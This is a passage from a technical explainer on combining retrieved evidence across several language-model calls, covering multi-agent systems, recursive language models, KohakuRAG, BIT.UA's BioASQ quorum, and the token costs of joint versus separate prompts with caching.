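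Sub-agents usually investigate different parts of a question, so the lead agent combines their findings instead of counting them as votes. It can connect linked facts, such as a film director's name and her birthplace, and can use a fact that only one sub-agent found. But it sees only the sub-agents' reports, so the answer can still be wrong if a report omits a necessary detail.

As Willison notes, Anthropic reported that its multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, and that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the text from the benefit of using more tokens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* recommends the approach for valuable tasks with many parallel parts, but advises against it when all the agents need the same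 context or depend heavily on one another.

### Recursive language models

A recursive language model divides the input itself by writing a program. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the whole input as a variable in a Python environment. At first, the main model receives only basic information about the input, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into slices and send selected slices to other model calls. The code stores the results in other variables, which the model uses to build its answer.

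*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design in which a model opens a separate context for a subproblem and passes only the answer back to the parent context.

The next table shows results for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the slices. CodeQA consists of questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus questions require facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, while OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries.

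| Design | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Whole input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Input as a variable, no further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input as a variable, with model calls on slices | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The zero for BrowseComp-Plus only means that the input didn't fit in the context window. Searching the text with code accounts for most of the improvement on the first two tests. The coding agent OpenCode did slightly better on both, scoring 64.0 and 94.0, when it could read the input from a file. The extra model calls mattered more on the OOLONG tests, where keyword searches can't replace reading each entry. But with another model, Qwen3-Coder, the extra calls lowered the CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0.

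On OOLONG, the program may count the results of its model calls, but these are labels for different entries, not alternative answers to the same question.

Zhang and colleagues found that the method consistently beat GPT-5 alone once the input exceeded about 16,000 tokens, which is far longer than a few short passages. On OOLONG, the average cost rose from $0.14 to $0.43 per task, and the calls ran one after another. Across the tests, a typical run cost less than sending GPT-5 the whole input, but a few runs that had trouble finding an answer raised the average.

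### KohakuRAG

Competition reports show which designs worked under real constraints, but they are weaker evidence of why, because teams tend to change the search, the prompt and the models together.

KohakuRAG won the WattBot 2025 Challenge, in which systems answered technical questions about AI's energy use from 32 documents. Yeh and colleagues limited the context to 8,000 tokens because they expected longer prompts to make answers worse. When the retrieved text exceeded the limit, the program dropped the lowest-ranked parts.

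They didn't test the limit itself, although it must have had a large effect if the program applied it throughout. In a typical configuration, the retrieved text averaged about 96,000 characters, or roughly 24,000 tokens, after the program removed exact duplicates. A limit of 8,000 tokens would discard two-thirds of that. Much of the retrieved text was still repetitive, since a search could return both a paragraph and a sentence from it. Removing these overlaps would have shortened the text by another quarter without losing information, but the competition entries didn't do so.

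More text also helped when the first search returned too little. With four results per search query, letting the program search again after an abstention raised the score from 0.488 to 0.827. With 16 results per query, it raised the score only from 0.837 to 0.871.

Yeh and colleagues ran the joint prompt repeatedly and voted over the outputs to make both the answers and the citations more consistent. The competition published one score during the contest and based the final ranking on another, computed on different questions.

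| System | Runs | Published score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with images | 1 | 0.901 | 0.839 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| gpt-oss-120b with added keyword search | 7 | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| Vote over five configurations | several | 0.902 | 0.861 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that voting makes results more stable. The seven-run system supports this, but the winning vote dropped 0.041 between the two scores, not much less than the single Gemini run's 0.062. The final score covered only about 96 questions, so one wrong value lowered it by almost 0.008, more than the winner's 0.003 lead over the second-placed team.

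### BIT.UA

BIT.UA, a team from the University of Aveiro, tried a vote and two alternatives at BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering. In the first of four batches, several models answered from the same retrieved documents, so the vote was across models rather than sources. The program took the majority answer on yes-or-no questions and returned "yes" in a tie. For lists, it kept the items that a minimum number of models had named, by default a majority.

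Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, replaced the vote because it treated every model as equally reliable and gave no way to check whether the documents supported an answer. They first tried a judge model, which scored the candidate answers for correctness, support in the documents and completeness. The program then kept the best candidate or merged several.

Their other method, the agent quorum, is closer to using separate prompts. Each agent starts with three randomly chosen documents and decides which to keep, and the program adds new ones between rounds. The agents see one another's arguments and can change their answers, much as the per-document agents do in MADAM-RAG. The quorum finishes with a joint prompt, in which another model writes the answer from the discussion and the full set of documents.

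The table shows the team's best system of each kind on single-fact questions, where a correct first guess earns a full point, a correct second guess half a point, and so on. The other columns show F1.

| Batch and method | Yes or no | Single fact | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, majority vote | 0.879 | 0.326 | 0.174 |
| 1, median of all competitors | 0.879 | 0.276 | 0.173 |
| 2, judge | 0.844 | 0.275 | 0.323 |
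| 2, agent quorum | 0.893 | 0.225 | 0.248 |
| 2, median of all competitors | 0.883 | 0.267 | 0.254 |
| 3, agent quorum | 0.895 | 0.471 | 0.314 |
| 3, median of all competitors | 0.804 | 0.324 | 0.245 |
| 4, agent quorum | 0.867 | 0.364 | 0.205 |
| 4, median of all competitors | 0.867 | 0.227 | 0.307 |

The judge was clearly better than the quorum on lists in the second batch. Ribeiro and colleagues say that it also outperformed majority voting, but these results don't include both methods on the same batch. Because the batches differ in difficulty, comparing each method with the median helps a little. On single facts, the vote was further above the median than the judge, which was barely above it. On lists, the judge did better than the vote relative to the median.

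The quorum's strongest overall results came in the third batch, when the document search that supplied the team's answering systems also did best. The search ranked 5th in that batch, compared with 34th in the first, 59th in the second and 13th in the fourth. Better documents may therefore explain part of the improvement. The third-batch scores are also consistent with a set of only 17 single-fact questions, in which case one question could change a system's score by almost 0.06.

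Using larger or more models didn't reliably help. In the third batch, a quorum of three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters scored 0.412 on single facts, compared with 0.382 for a quorum made up mostly of large commercial models. Combining four quorums took about 17 model calls per question and still scored below the best single quorum. The small quorum took about four calls, enough for three agents and a final answer, and further rounds of discussion would add more.

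### Calculating the cost

Suppose there are *k* sources with *t* tokens each, and every prompt needs *c* tokens of instructions and the question. The input lengths are

$$\text{joint} = c + kt, \qquad \text{separate} = k(c+t)$$

The difference is (*k* − 1)*c*, because separate prompts repeat the instructions but not the retrieved text. Separate prompts therefore need much more input than a joint prompt when the instructions are long and the passages short, as in KCMF, and only slightly more when the passages are long. Running the joint prompt *k* times takes a total input of *k*(*c* + *kt*), since each run also repeats all the sources.

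Prompt caching can remove much of this difference. Many providers store the processed beginning of a prompt and charge less when another request starts with the same tokens. If reused tokens cost a fraction *r* of the normal price, and the instructions come first, the costs become

$$\text{separate} = c + kt + r(k-1)c$$

$$\text{repeated joint} = (c+kt)\,(1+r(k-1))$$

The table uses three sources, 1,500 tokens of instructions and *r* = 0.1. The first row of results has roughly the same proportions as one of KCMF's test sets.

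| Tokens per source | Joint, once | Separate | Separate, cached | Joint, three times | Joint, three times, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,100 | 5,100 | 2,400 | 6,300 | 2,520 |
| 5,000 | 16,500 | 19,500 | 16,800 | 49,500 | 19,800 |

With short passages and caching, repeating the joint prompt costs only 5% more than using separate prompts, so a developer can compare the two kinds of vote at nearly equal cost. These figures hold only if every repeated call finds the stored text in the cache. Three calls sent at the same moment may all miss it, and some providers charge extra to store a prompt or don't cache short ones.

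Caching can also conflict with a good prompt layout, such as KohakuRAG's, which puts the question and instructions last. Separate prompts in that order begin with different sources, so there is almost nothing to reuse. Repeating a joint prompt avoids this because each copy is identical, unless the developer shuffles the sources.

Parallel calls save time but not tokens. The program has to wait for the slowest call, so if each has a 5% chance of a long delay, the chance that at least one of three is late is 14%. Each call also produces its own output, which usually costs more per token than input. A model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering yes or no will write about 6,000 over three calls, and caching the prompt doesn't reduce that.
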